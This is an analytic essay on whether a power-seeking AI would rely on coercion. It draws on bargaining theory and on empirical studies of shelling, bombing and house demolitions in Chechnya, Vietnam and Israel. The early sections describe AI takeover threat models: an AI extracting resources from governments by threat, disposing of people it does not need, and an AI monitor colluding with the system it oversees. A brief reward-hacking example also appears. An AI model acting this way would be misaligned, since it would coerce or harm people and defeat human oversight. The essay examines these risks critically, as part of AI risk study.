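Critics of the power-seeking argument often reply that people who want things usually buy them, because theft and violence are risky, make enemies and destroy some of what the attacker wanted. An AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money, buy steel and obey the law without caring about anyone. *AGI and war*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a version of this objection from Garett Jones, who points out that powerful people today generally trade with the powerless instead of destroying them. The post replies that most of the value of production now goes to human labour, so destroying people would destroy the most valuable thing there is. This could change once AI can do the work. History also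 gives some reason to doubt the objection, since European colonists in the Americas took a great deal of land by conquest even though they could often buy it for a few manufactured goods.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes up the dispute using the bargaining model of war, which starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Suppose an AI and a human government both want resources worth 100, the AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a war for them, and the war would cost each side 10. The AI can expect 60 from fighting and the government 20. Any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better for both. (These figures are invented.)

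The deal can fail for two reasons. First, the government may misjudge the AI's strength. If it wrongly thinks the AI has only a 40 percent chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and won't accept a deal that gives the AI the 60 it wants. Second, the AI may be unable to commit to the deal. Suppose it will have a 95 percent chance of winning next year. It could then demand at least 85, leaving the government at most 15, so the government would do better to fight now unless the AI can credibly promise not to use its new strength. The paper argues that both problems are especially likely between AI and humanity, partly because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work.

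A peaceful deal can still involve coercion. In this example, the government gives up at least 60 because it would otherwise face a war, so the AI gets most of the resources by threat alone. If the model is right, a rational AI would have reason to avoid violence, but it could still use its strength to get better terms.

An AI might also make more believable threats and promises than a government can. Omohundro describes a system that adds a desire for revenge to its own goals and shows its enemies the change. Bostrom describes one that adopts keeping its word as a goal and lets others check. A system that could do both would largely escape the assurance dilemma. But this works only if people can tell what the AI's goals are. Thorstad, who is otherwise sceptical of the power-seeking argument, agrees that even current systems are hard to interpret.

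### When an AI doesn't need people

Coercion works through the victim's choices, so it is worth using only on people who can help or get in the way. An AI that only wants people to stop interfering could threaten them, but it could also lock them out of its computers, move its equipment out of their reach, or kill them. Bostrom notes that people could be threats to a superintelligent agent and are certainly physical resources. The agent could remove those threats or use those resources without needing people to obey it.

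*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes an early formal model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. The agent is willing to drain regions it doesn't care about. Anyone living in such a region could lose everything without receiving a demand, which might be worse for them than coercion because they couldn't save themselves by complying. Thorstad objects that models like this assume agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

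Whether a control-maximizing AI needs people alive depends on how its goal measures their obedience. If the goal is to minimize acts of disobedience, an empty town meets it perfectly. If the goal is to maximize the share of people who obey, the AI can raise that share by removing the disobedient. It has a reason to keep everyone alive only if the goal is something like maximizing the number of people who obey.

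### Four methods and two targets

Suppose a controller governs 100 households and can spend a fixed yearly budget on one of four methods: paying people, persuading them, watching them closely and imposing small fines, or terrorizing them with killings and torture. It might want as many households as possible to stay visibly quiet this month, or to work well, pay taxes and report crimes over the next ten years. The figures below are invented to show how the choice of method depends on the goal.

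| Method | Quiet this month | Cooperating in year 1 | Change each year | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | 97 | 70 | −7 | 38.5 |
| Surveillance and small fines | 90 | 65 | −3 | 51.5 |
| Payment | 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 40 | +5 | 62.5 |

In this example, terror is the best way to keep people quiet this month, and persuasion is the worst. The ranking reverses if the goal is average cooperation over ten years, because frightened people cooperate at first but then hide their money, work slowly or leave, while persuasion starts slowly and becomes more effective.

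The result depends heavily on how fast cooperation falls under terror. If only one household a year stopped cooperating, instead of seven, terror's ten-year average would be 65.5 and it would come first on both targets. We can't settle Miller's claim by reasoning about optimization alone, because the answer also depends on how real people respond to fear over time.

Which method ranks first also depends on the controller's patience. If each year counts only half as much as the year before, terror ranks first even when the goal is cooperation over ten years, because the early years outweigh all the later ones. An impatient AI could therefore prefer terror even if it correctly predicted the long-term damage.

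A controller may also aim for quiet because it can easily count protests but can't easily tell whether people who praise it mean what they say. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered. An AI that scored itself by visible dissent might similarly close the newspapers that reported protests, or frighten people until they complained only in private. The badly chosen measure would then lead it to choose terror, even if terror was a poor way to get what its designers wanted.

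### If AI replaces soldiers, informers and workers

The ten-year column matters only to a controller that needs the households to cooperate. If machines grow the food, run the factories and pay for the government, a hostile and unproductive population harms the controller much less. People might still rebel or commit sabotage, but that risk is closer to what the first column measures, where terror did best. If the controller doesn't need the people at all, it might do even better by confining or killing them.

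Machine soldiers would also reduce the guard problem. A ruler wouldn't have to worry as much that his troops would refuse to fire on a crowd or seize power themselves, so terror would be less risky for him. But machine informers might reduce his need for terror, because milder penalties could be enough if the informers distinguished the guilty from the innocent more accurately.

The order in which AI takes over these jobs could matter too. If obedient machines replace the soldiers first, the ruler has an unusually strong reason to coerce people, because he still needs them to work and has little to fear from them. If AI then replaces the workers as well, he has less reason to force people to work, but also less reason to feed them. If AI replaces the workers first, he still has to keep his human soldiers loyal, and they may have families in the population.

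The guard problem might also return in a new form. A ruler has to trust whoever builds and controls his machines, and the machines themselves. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that an AI that monitors another AI will collude with it by approving behaviour it knows is dangerous. Even copies of the same system might each want power for themselves. A control-maximizing AI that used other AIs as guards could face the same problem.

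### Could a coercive regime last forever?

The careers organization 80,000 Hours has examined whether AI could enable "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years or even permanently. Such a regime would have to emerge, dominate a large part of the world, and then secure its position. Totalitarian regimes so far have been terrible but short by this standard. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s.

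80,000 Hours gives three main reasons why such regimes have ended: outside enemies, resistance at home, and the death of the ruler. Advanced AI might help a regime survive all three. It could give one state a large enough military advantage to defeat its rivals or frighten them into submission. Surveillance could find domestic opponents and foreign competitors before they became dangerous. The ruler could also put an AI in charge of the army and the police and instruct it to pursue the same goals after his death. Techniques such as digital error correction might keep those goals from changing, so that no successor could reform the system.

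This argument doesn't require coercion to be efficient, so stable totalitarianism could be possible even if Miller is wrong about coercion as an optimization strategy. Today a government that wastes its people's talents risks losing a war or falling behind its neighbours, but a regime with no rivals could waste them indefinitely. Its cruelty might last because the founder wanted it and nobody could remove the system that carried it out, even if another method would have produced more obedience.

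But the obstacles are large. No state has come close to dominating the world, and others would have strong reasons to resist one that tried. New technology could help dissidents share information as well as help police find them. The AI would also have to cope with centuries of social and technical change that its designers couldn't foresee, without drifting from its instructions. 80,000 Hours estimates a 5 percent chance that a would-be eternal dictator would succeed if he tried and success were technically possible, and it puts the overall risk over roughly the next century below 1 percent. It calls the calculation highly simplified and is very unsure of the numbers.

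80,000 Hours cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He worries that fear of other disasters, including dangerous AI, could lead governments to accept the surveillance and central control that such a regime would need. His estimate covers a much longer period than the lower figure does, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

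## Natural experiments in wartime violence

Armies tend to shell villages where they already expect trouble, so researchers measuring how people respond to terror look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decided which places were attacked. Two of these gave opposite results. In Chechnya, rebels attacked less often after Russian shells hit a village, while in Vietnam, American bombing made the rebels stronger.

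### Random shelling in Chechnya

Russia's second war in Chechnya began in 1999. By the spring of 2000 the rebels had given up open battle, and seventy or eighty small bands, mostly organized by village, were ambushing patrols and laying mines. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) studies 159 Russian artillery strikes fired at or near settlements from two bases between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people.

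Lyall argues that the shells landed almost at random. About 71 percent came from a base at Shali, where the gunners followed a doctrine called harassment and interdiction. They fired at random times and for varying periods, without evidence that rebels were at the target, to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. The rest came from Khankala, where drunkenness and accidents were the main causes of the shelling. One Russian commander said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay" and then start drinking again. A village's size, altitude or poverty barely helped predict whether shells would hit it.

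The shells hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range. In case the targeting wasn't entirely random, Lyall paired each strike with an unshelled village that resembled the target in size, poverty, terrain and several other characteristics, and that had similar numbers of rebel attacks and Russian raids in the 90 days before the strike. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a mountain village of 540 people that the Russians shelled in June 2005, with Guni, a village of 710 that was also poor and had been just as quiet.

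In the shelled villages, attacks fell from an average of 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after it. In the paired villages they fell from 2.15 to 2.05 over the same dates. The average drop was therefore 0.51 attacks larger in the shelled villages, a relative fall of 24 percent. Over all the strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks than expected, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 28 to 136.

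The result held when Lyall left out Grozny, the capital, and when he looked at each base separately. The rebels don't seem to have moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. In villages within five kilometres of a shelled one, attacks fell by about 7 percent, compared with 6 percent near the unshelled villages. Even strikes that killed people led to fewer attacks in the following 90 days, which seems inconsistent with the idea that deaths set off immediate revenge.

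However, it isn't clear that the shelling worked as coercion. If shells land at random, people who help the rebels are in no more danger than people who don't, so p equals q and nobody has a reason to obey. The randomness makes the study convincing, but it also makes it a poor test of threats. Some villagers evidently knew the shelling was random, because they petitioned the Russian authorities to stop it and blamed drunken soldiers.

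Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the rebels for the danger and pressed them to stop. That could happen if people believed, rightly or wrongly, that the Russians were punishing them for rebel attacks. Or the shells may have kept fighters from moving around, as the doctrine intended, which would be closer to brute force than to coercion. Unexploded shells made some forests so dangerous that aid groups shipped firewood to heavily wooded districts. Lyall had no detailed records of who joined the rebels or who pressured them, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

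Lyall also warns against drawing conclusions about who wins wars from what happens in 90 days. And because the Russian army never seriously tried to win people over, we can't learn from the study whether shelling worked better than the alternatives.

### Revenge after ninety days

Souleimanov and Siroky (2016), in *Random or Retributive?*, accept that attacks declined at first in the places the Russians hit, but they deny that this makes the violence effective. Using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005, they distinguish random violence, such as drunken shelling, from retributive violence, in which soldiers punish a whole village in retaliation. After random violence, people took revenge in the same area, but not for at least six months. After retributive violence, they waited at least nine months and attacked somewhere else, for fear of bringing another punishment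 on their own village.

A count that stops after 90 days would miss all of this. Suppose a village normally sees six attacks every three months. After a strike the number falls to four for two quarters, then rises to nine for the next two. The researcher who stops at 90 days records a fall of a third, but over the year there have been 26 attacks instead of 24. (These figures are invented.)

The retributive cases are awkward for both sides of the debate. Fear of what the soldiers would do deterred people, in a sense, from fighting near home, which was what the local commander wanted. But they attacked in another commander's area instead.

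Lyall had considered whether revenge might come slowly. The first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks and became less likely after that, so he concluded that a longer window would add little. But rebels were already attacking these villages about twice every 90 days, so the first attack may have had nothing to do with the strike. A test based only on the first attack can't detect a wave of revenge attacks that starts after several ordinary attacks.

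Souleimanov and Siroky's ethnographic accounts can show that people took delayed revenge and why they delayed, but they are much less useful for judging whether the later attacks outnumbered any that the shelling prevented. Lyall also points out that testimony from victims who became rebels leaves out those who decided against joining. By his figures, the rebellion shrank from between 10,000 and 12,000 fighters at the start of the war to only 500 to 750 active ones in 2005. Delayed revenge didn't rebuild it in those years, though artillery was only one of many things that could have weakened it.

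### Bombing and control in Vietnam

The United States dropped more than twice as many tons of explosives in the Vietnam War as in the Second World War, and much of this fell on South Vietnam, the country it was defending. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) compared more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets between July and December 1969. American advisers had rated each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full Vietcong control. Pilots' reports gave the location of each air strike, and the study counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike fell within two kilometres of its centre.

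The Americans bombed hamlets under full Vietcong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would mainly reflect where they chose to bomb. Kocher and colleagues compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Among those under full Vietcong control, 74 percent of the hamlets bombed in September were still under full Vietcong control in December, compared with 51 percent of the others. Among those under moderate Vietcong control, 39 percent of the bombed hamlets had moved towards the government, compared with half of the rest.

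But the Americans may have bombed the hamlets where they were already in the most trouble. Two hamlets can have the same rating in July even though the Vietcong are gaining ground in one and losing it in the other. Kocher and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for Vietcong strength in the surrounding district and by matching similar hamlets. They also used an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the amount of bombing.

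Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object to the instrument, which was Vietcong strength in July and August. Vietcong strength in those months attracted bombs in September, but it must also have directly affected Vietcong strength in the autumn, because guerrillas who hold a hamlet in August will often still hold it in November whether or not anyone bombs it. The estimated effect of the bombing could therefore reflect the rebels' persistence instead.

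### Decided by rounding

Dell and Querubin found a better instrument in how the United States calculated hamlet security scores during the war. From July 1969, advisers collected answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet. A mainframe computer turned the answers into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), which planners considered among other factors when they allocated air strikes.

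The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it first treated all five levels of security as equally likely. It then revised the odds after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from new evidence, and rounded the average level. For example, a hamlet with a 50 percent chance of being a 5 and a 50 percent chance of being a 4 would average 4.5, which the program rounded up to 5. With chances of 49 and 51 percent, it would average 4.49 and get a 4. Fixed rules then combined the 19 rounded numbers into the overall score.

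The exact position of these thresholds had no military meaning. For one group of questions, the designers asked field officers to supply the probabilities, got very different answers, threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. The planners saw only the final whole number, so they couldn't know that a hamlet rated 4 had nearly been rated 5.

Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores from computer tapes and uncatalogued military papers. They compared about 12,200 hamlets, each at the time it first came close to a threshold. Hamlets just below and just above a threshold had been similar until then. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above. The average was 28 percent. During a trial in 1969, when the computer produced scores but nobody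 passed them on, rounding made no difference to the bombing. Once the scores were in use, rounding had no immediate effect on where ground troops went, so later differences between the hamlets probably came from the strikes.

The table gives Dell and Querubin's estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average amount over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Average (%) | Effect of average bombing (percentage points) |
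|---|---|---|
| Vietcong guerrilla squad in the village | 38 | +27 |
| Active Vietcong political network | 25 | +25 |
| Vietcong extort money from residents | 27 | +23 |
| Armed Vietcong present in a given month | 19 | +15 |
| Vietcong attack in a given month | 16 | +9 |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70 | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84 | −21 |
| Access to a primary school | 88 | −16 |
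| People take part in non-communist civic groups | 29 | −13 |

The guerrilla squads are the most relevant evidence on backlash because their members came from the village itself. An increase meant that more local people were fighting, not just that Vietcong units had moved in from elsewhere. The fall in tax collection suggests that the government was also losing cooperation. Dell and Querubin found no clear effect of bombing on hamlet populations, although some American strategists had hoped it would drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them more easily.

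The estimates are less certain than the table suggests. Being just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by only about 4.4 percentage points over the rest of the war, while the average hamlet had strikes in 26 percent of months. To estimate the effect of average bombing, Dell and Querubin in effect multiplied the observed differences by about six, which assumes that each extra month of strikes does similar damage. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 5 to 49 points for the guerrilla squads and 2 to 47 for tax collection. The estimates for attacks and civic groups are just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

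Military records and surveys by Vietnamese interviewers showed the same pattern as the American advisers' reports, which makes it less likely that the advisers were exaggerating Vietcong activity to justify the bombing.

The results apply to hamlets that the Americans bombed because of how their scores were rounded. If planners had good intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its score, so the study doesn't measure what well-informed strikes achieved.

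### How bombing led to more bombing

When bombing made a hamlet less secure, the advisers reported this in their answers at the end of the quarter, the computer lowered the hamlet's score, and planners became more likely to bomb it again.

Suppose two hamlets have unrounded scores of 4.49 and 4.51. These round to 4 and 5, so the first hamlet gets more bombs. Some of its young men form a guerrilla squad, and by the next quarter its unrounded score has dropped to 4.1. The two hamlets were almost identical at first but are now different, and the planners seem to have been right to worry about the first one.

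The planners treated a measure of danger as a measure of where bombing would help. An AI trying to pacify the countryside could make the same mistake if it had learned to predict which hamlets were dangerous but not how its own bombing affected them. It would keep escalating, and each new score would appear to justify the last decision.

But Dell and Querubin found this error largely in data that the American military had collected during the war. A system that compared hamlets on either side of a threshold, or withheld bombs from a few hamlets at random, could have used the same kind of data to detect that its bombing was backfiring. So the Vietnamese case gives some support to the idea that an automated system could drift into brutality by failing to check its results. This differs from Miller's suggestion that a system would converge on coercion because coercion works.

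### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting the same rebels. The US Marine Corps commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the US Army commanded the region next to it. The Marines put small units in villages to work with local militias, built schools and provided medical care. The Army relied more on large raids and heavy fire. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, once summed up his strategy against the rebels in one word, "firepower". In 1967 the Army replaced a Marine division in some districts, and according to the military historian Austin Long, it used 88 percent of its artillery rounds there for harassment and interdiction. Russian gunners later followed the same practice at Shali.

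Within 25 kilometres of the boundary, hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Vietcong presence and 48 points less likely to suffer a Vietcong attack. They also had better schooling and health care. People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans. For that comparison, Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 kilometres away because so few surveyed hamlets lay near the boundary. But the Vietcong's political network was about equally active on both sides, so the Marines' approach seems to have reduced the fighting without removing the rebels' organization.

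This comparison tests Miller's claim more directly than comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets, because it sets heavy violence against another method. But the evidence is weaker than for the bombing. The comparison near the boundary covers only 302 hamlets in 64 villages, and the Marines may have differed from the Army in other ways, such as how long their officers stayed in combat posts. The Marines also carried guns and fought the Vietcong. Their results could have come from the schools, from soldiers who lived close enough to protect people, or just from firing fewer shells. Dell and Querubin can't separate these explanations, and they can't say whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

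### Demolishing houses in the Palestinian territories

The Israeli army used selective and indiscriminate punishment at the same time during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor 2015) compares the effects of two kinds of house demolition. In punitive demolitions, the army destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide bombers and of other people it suspected or had convicted of violence against Israelis. In precautionary demolitions, it destroyed houses because of their location, such as near an army post or along Gaza's border with Egypt, to keep snipers from using them. The army chose these houses regardless of whether their owners had done anything.

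A government can't punish a suicide bomber after a successful attack, but it can threaten something he cares about. Punitive house demolitions were meant to make potential bombers think about what would happen to their families. Israeli officials mentioned cases in which relatives had contacted the army to stop an attack and save their home.

Benmelech and colleagues used records of punitive demolitions from 2000 to 2005 and of precautionary ones for 2004 and 2005. They looked at how the number of suicide attackers from each district changed in the month after demolitions there, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all districts at once. An increase of one standard deviation in punitive demolitions, roughly a typical variation in their number, went with 11.7 percent fewer suicide attackers from an average district. The same increase in precautionary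 demolitions went with 48.7 percent more. (We can't conclude that precautionary demolitions were four times as powerful, since a typical variation may mean a different number of houses for each kind.)

The army chose which houses to demolish and when, so these demolitions were a less clean natural experiment than the rounding in Vietnam. It might have demolished houses in places where it already saw violence building. Punitive demolitions also required soldiers to enter Palestinian towns and impose curfews, so other operations at the same time might have stopped some attacks by force. To address these problems, Benmelech and colleagues used chance delays in the army's approval process and adjusted for curfews and killings. The results stayed much the same.

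The word "selective" needs some care here, because the people who lost their homes in punitive demolitions included parents and children who may have known nothing about an attack. Human rights organizations challenged the policy in court for this reason. But even if the threat was unjust to the people it harmed, it gave potential attackers a reason to obey, because a family's home was much safer if nobody in the family took part in an attack. Precautionary demolitions gave nobody such a reason, since a family near an army post could lose its house whatever its members did.

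In a 2010 version of the study, Benmelech and colleagues reported that the deterrent effect also faded over time and with distance from the demolished house. They warned that punitive demolitions may have increased other kinds of attack, which they did not count. The study is therefore evidence that a well-aimed threat can deter a particular act for a while, but not that such threats pacify a population.

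### Why the results differ

Selectivity explains the contrast between the two kinds of demolition, but not the contrast between Chechnya and Vietnam, because both armies fired on whole villages. If anything, the Americans came closer to making a proper threat than the Russian gunners at Shali, who fired on a random schedule and demanded nothing. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy had argued that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by making its consequences worse, and American planes dropped leaflets with a picture of a ruined village and the warning "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this".

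The American threat offered villagers no believable way to stay safe. One leaflet told them to protect themselves by asking the Vietcong to leave, but unarmed villagers could hardly make armed guerrillas go. Leaflets could also drift for many kilometres, so people who found one didn't know whether the warning was meant for them. The extra bombs in Dell and Querubin's study fell because of rounding, which villagers couldn't influence. This explains why the threat failed to deter people, but it doesn't explain why random shelling in Chechnya should have worked better.

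Kocher and colleagues suggest that the choice of outcome may matter. Lyall counted attacks, but rebels who completely control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks can mean that they are winning. But Dell and Querubin measured both attacks and the Vietcong's presence in Vietnam, and attacks seem to have risen along with presence. The estimate for attacks is uncertain, but it shows no sign of the fall that Lyall found.

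The length of time studied doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the Vietnam studies found a backlash within about the same period as Lyall's 90 days. Dell and Querubin found that average bombing cut a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points in the next quarter, and Kocher and colleagues found more Vietcong control three months after the strikes. If Souleimanov and Siroky are right, the shelling in Chechnya eventually produced a backlash too, but we would still need to explain why it took at least six months there and much less in Vietnam.

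The amount of violence doesn't explain these results in any simple way. The Americans dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every person in South Vietnam, while Lyall recorded 159 strikes in Chechnya over five and a half years. If indiscriminate violence worked whenever there was enough of it, we would expect it to have worked in Vietnam. Zhukov could reasonably reply that the amount needed depends on the strength of the rebels and on how much each side knows, and that the strikes Lyall recorded were a small part of what Russia did in Chechnya. But then we can't tell from the quantity of bombs alone whether an army has passed the threshold.

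The hamlets near the thresholds may also have been unusual. About four in five were near one of the two highest thresholds, where the government was relatively secure and the Vietcong had room to grow. In the Chechen villages, rebels were already active, and many of the people willing to fight may have joined before the shelling. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Kocher and colleagues found that bombing also helped the Vietcong keep hamlets they already controlled.

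The remaining explanation is the strength and isolation of the rebels, which Kocher and colleagues also suggest. The Vietcong had a party hierarchy, fighters who could come from other districts, and support from North Vietnam. Villagers who wanted them to stop had little influence over them, and those who wanted protection or revenge had a strong organization to join. The Chechen rebels fought in small village bands that depended on their neighbours, and by 2005 few were left. Angry villagers could put more pressure on these rebels and had less reason to expect that joining them would bring safety. This agrees with Kalyvas's view that indiscriminate violence backfires mainly where rebels can offer protection.

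Rebel strength is the explanation that best fits the evidence from Chechnya and Vietnam, but nobody has tested it within either war by checking whether shelling backfired more in villages where rebels were stronger. The wars also differed in terrain, decade, type of weapon and whether the army was foreign. With only two wars, we can't tell how much rebel strength mattered compared with other differences.

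## Comparisons across wars, regimes and protest movements

Other studies compare dozens of conflicts at once. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the rounding of hamlet scores in Vietnam, because the violence wasn't assigned by chance. However, they cover many more governments, including some extremely brutal ones, and several follow each conflict to its end.

### Chechnya month by month

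Zhukov tests the threshold effect with incident reports from Memorial, a Russian human rights organization. The reports cover 14 Chechen districts from May 2000 to March 2012 and include 35,130 government operations and 9,451 rebel attacks. Zhukov estimates how many attacks to expect in a district in the month after a given number of operations.

Russian forces were more active where they expected trouble, so Zhukov reweights the data. Months in which the government did what its circumstances would predict, such as repressing heavily in a rugged district, count for less, and surprising months count for more. Zhukov also allows for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all of them at once. The main model is

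log(attacks next month) = a + bT + cT²,

where T is the number of government operations this month and a stands for everything else. If b is positive and c is negative, attacks rise with T, reach a peak and then fall.

In an average district, the model predicts fewer than one attack after a month with no operations, 18 attacks after a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one attack after a month with 250.

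But the formula itself produces part of this result. On a logarithmic scale, its curve is always symmetrical around the peak. If the peak is at 125 operations, for example, the prediction for 250 has to equal the prediction for zero. The average district had 17 operations a month and the highest count was 346, so the shape of the curve depends mostly on quieter months, and there are few extreme ones to check it against.

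Zhukov therefore tries a second model, which allows a sudden break at whatever level fits the data best. Predicted attacks rise from fewer than one to 26 at 100 operations and 297 at 187, then drop to fewer than 20 and stay level. The fall is still there, but no district ever had more than 64 attacks in a month, so the model must be badly wrong just before the break, which makes the size of the drop hard to believe.

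Zhukov counts an arrest and an air strike each as one operation, so a month with 250 operations wasn't necessarily a month of mass killing. Zhirukhina (2018), in *Protecting the state*, found that in the later years of the conflict, from 2007 to 2014, Russian agencies in the North Caucasus had cut indiscriminate violence to an insignificant level and relied more on selective violence, arrests and seizures of weapons. Zhukov's data cover about two-thirds of that period. If attacks fell after a wave of arrests, that may be because the rebels were in jail, which would be a success for brute force rather than for threats.

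Read literally, the curve also implies that 250 operations work no better than none, since fewer than one attack follows in either case. Zhukov accepts something like this, writing that under the theory governments have reason "to repress massively or not at all". Attacks may be rare after no operations because the Russians did nothing mainly in places without rebels, and the reweighting didn't fully correct for this. If so, we have even less reason to trust the correction in the months with the most operations, where there are fewer cases to compare.

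### The same test in 71 countries

Zhukov repeats the analysis for 71 countries, using four datasets on political violence. For each dataset, the table shows the share of countries where attacks rose and then fell as repression increased, and the share where they only rose.

| Data | Countries | Rise then fall, main model (%) | Rise then fall, model with a break (%) | Only rise, main model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
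| ACLED (armed conflict and protest) | 52 | 94 | 96 | 4 |
| UCDP-GED (organized violence) | 33 | 85 | 94 | 12 |
| SCAD (social conflict) | 35 | 71 | 80 | 9 |
| PITF (atrocities) | 24 | 60 | 65 | 5 |

The pattern is common in all four datasets, so Chechnya was probably not an anomaly. But in the data on atrocities, 35 percent of countries fit neither description, so the result depends partly on which events researchers record. Zhukov also acknowledges that these models do less than the Chechen ones to correct for governments repressing more where they face more trouble.

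In the main model, the turning points typically lie about ten standard deviations above the average monthly repression in a province. Zhukov concludes that most governments never reach that level, and that this is why so many researchers find backlash. Because the turning points are so high, the falling half of the curve depends on a small number of months of extreme repression.

Governments with more secret police agencies seem to need less violence to reach the turning point. In countries in roughly the top tenth for number of agencies, the median turning point was 5.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 11.5 elsewhere. But when Zhukov measures the turning point as a share of the highest monthly repression on record, the medians are nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.51. The model with a break shows a clearer gap on both scales, so the direction of the difference is more certain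 than its size.

Governments also did not get their secret police at random. Zhukov argues that rulers build more agencies when they face more dangerous opponents, which should raise their turning points. However, a state that can run several secret services probably also has better roads, more loyal officials and tighter control of the press, any of which could lower the turning point.

The data also allow a rough test of whether rebel strength explains the contrast between Chechnya and Vietnam. If it does, governments should need more violence against rebels with foreign backers. Zhukov finds only weak signs of this. The median turning point is the same with and without foreign military support when measured in standard deviations, and slightly higher with support when measured as a share of the maximum (0.52 against 0.50 in the main model). Fewer than half the countries had usable records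 on foreign support, though, and foreign states choose which rebels to help, so the explanation may still be right.

### Who won the war

A fall in attacks next month may have little effect on how a war ends. *Paths to Victory*, a 2013 RAND study, started with 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. It excluded one war with an unclear result, as well as wars that the researchers thought governments were bound to lose because colonial rule or apartheid was ending. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59, including wars with mixed outcomes in which the government came out ahead.

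Thirty-three of the governments used both escalating repression and collective punishment, a combination the researchers called "crush them". Ten of these won, or 30 percent. By subtraction, 18 of the other 26 won, or 69 percent. Some governments may have turned brutal because they were already losing, which could explain part of the gap.

The researchers also scored each government by subtracting the number of its bad practices from the number of its good ones. Every government with a positive score won, and every government with a negative score lost. This result is partly circular, because the good practices included having the support of most people in the area of conflict and expanding the territory under secure control. The researchers scored these in the decisive phase of the war, when a government doing them is already close to winning. An earlier scorecard had separated the first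 30 cases in much the same way, so the later cases were partly a new test, but they don't remove this circularity.

The researchers distinguished popular support from tangible support, meaning the rebels' ability to get recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and places to hide. In 14 wars, the government cut off much of the rebels' tangible support but not their popular support, and it won 12. In three wars, most people supported the government but the rebels' supplies kept coming, and the government lost all three. This suggests that a government can win without being liked, contrary to the theory that it must win "hearts and minds". But cutting off supplies doesn't always require threats, since a government can do it by closing a border.

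Dictatorships have also done better against insurgents than many Western writers expect. *Death Solves All Problems* (Byman, 2016) finds that autocracies won 16 of the 40 such wars in RAND's cases and lost 12, with mostly mixed results in the rest. Byman thinks this is almost as good as democracies' record. Some of the winners were extremely brutal. The Soviet Union deported roughly a tenth of the Baltic states' population during and after the Second World War to crush resistance there, which deprived the guerrillas of people who fed them.

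Deportation on that scale works largely as brute force, since a farmer deported to Siberia can't bring the rebels food whether or not he is afraid. Autocracies also censored the news, planted agents among the rebels and bought off elites. Egypt's government, for example, won the religious establishment's help against jihadists in the 1990s by giving it more influence. We therefore can't tell from a dictatorship's victory how much its cruelty contributed. Byman also points to Somoza's regime in Nicaragua, which repressed people on a vast scale and still fell.

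### Hazelton's ugly victories

In *Bullets Not Ballots*, Hazelton makes the most direct case for force. In her theory, the government first makes deals with rival elites, such as warlords and community leaders, who supply fighters and information. It then uses force to cut the rebels off from food and other resources, often by controlling civilians. Finally, it attacks the rebels until they can't or won't keep fighting. She considers both the deals and the violence necessary.

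Hazelton counts a government as successful if it has destroyed the rebels, bought them off or reduced them to irrelevance. Metz (2022), in *Book Review*, points out that this measures military victory rather than whether a better peace followed. Hazelton's article *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy*, which preceded her book, also requires that serious violence not return within five years. She selected campaigns since 1945 in which a Western democracy helped a government win. Supporters of political reform most often cited these campaigns as proof of their own theory.

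Studying successful campaigns is a good way to test whether reform is necessary. If governments won the model campaigns without much reform, reform can't be essential. But the sample leaves out campaigns that governments lost, where violence may have been just as common, so we can't learn from it how often violence fails.

The main case is Malaya, where Britain fought communist rebels from the late 1940s. The Belfer Center's *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, a policy brief by Hazelton, describes a much harsher campaign than the model of restraint many officers later took it to be. British forces burned down communities, moved about half a million civilians into guarded settlements, deported more than 30,000 people and held 34,000 without trial for more than 28 days. Hazelton argues that the government never gained popular support and made no concession that explains its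 victory, since Britain had already planned for Malayan independence.

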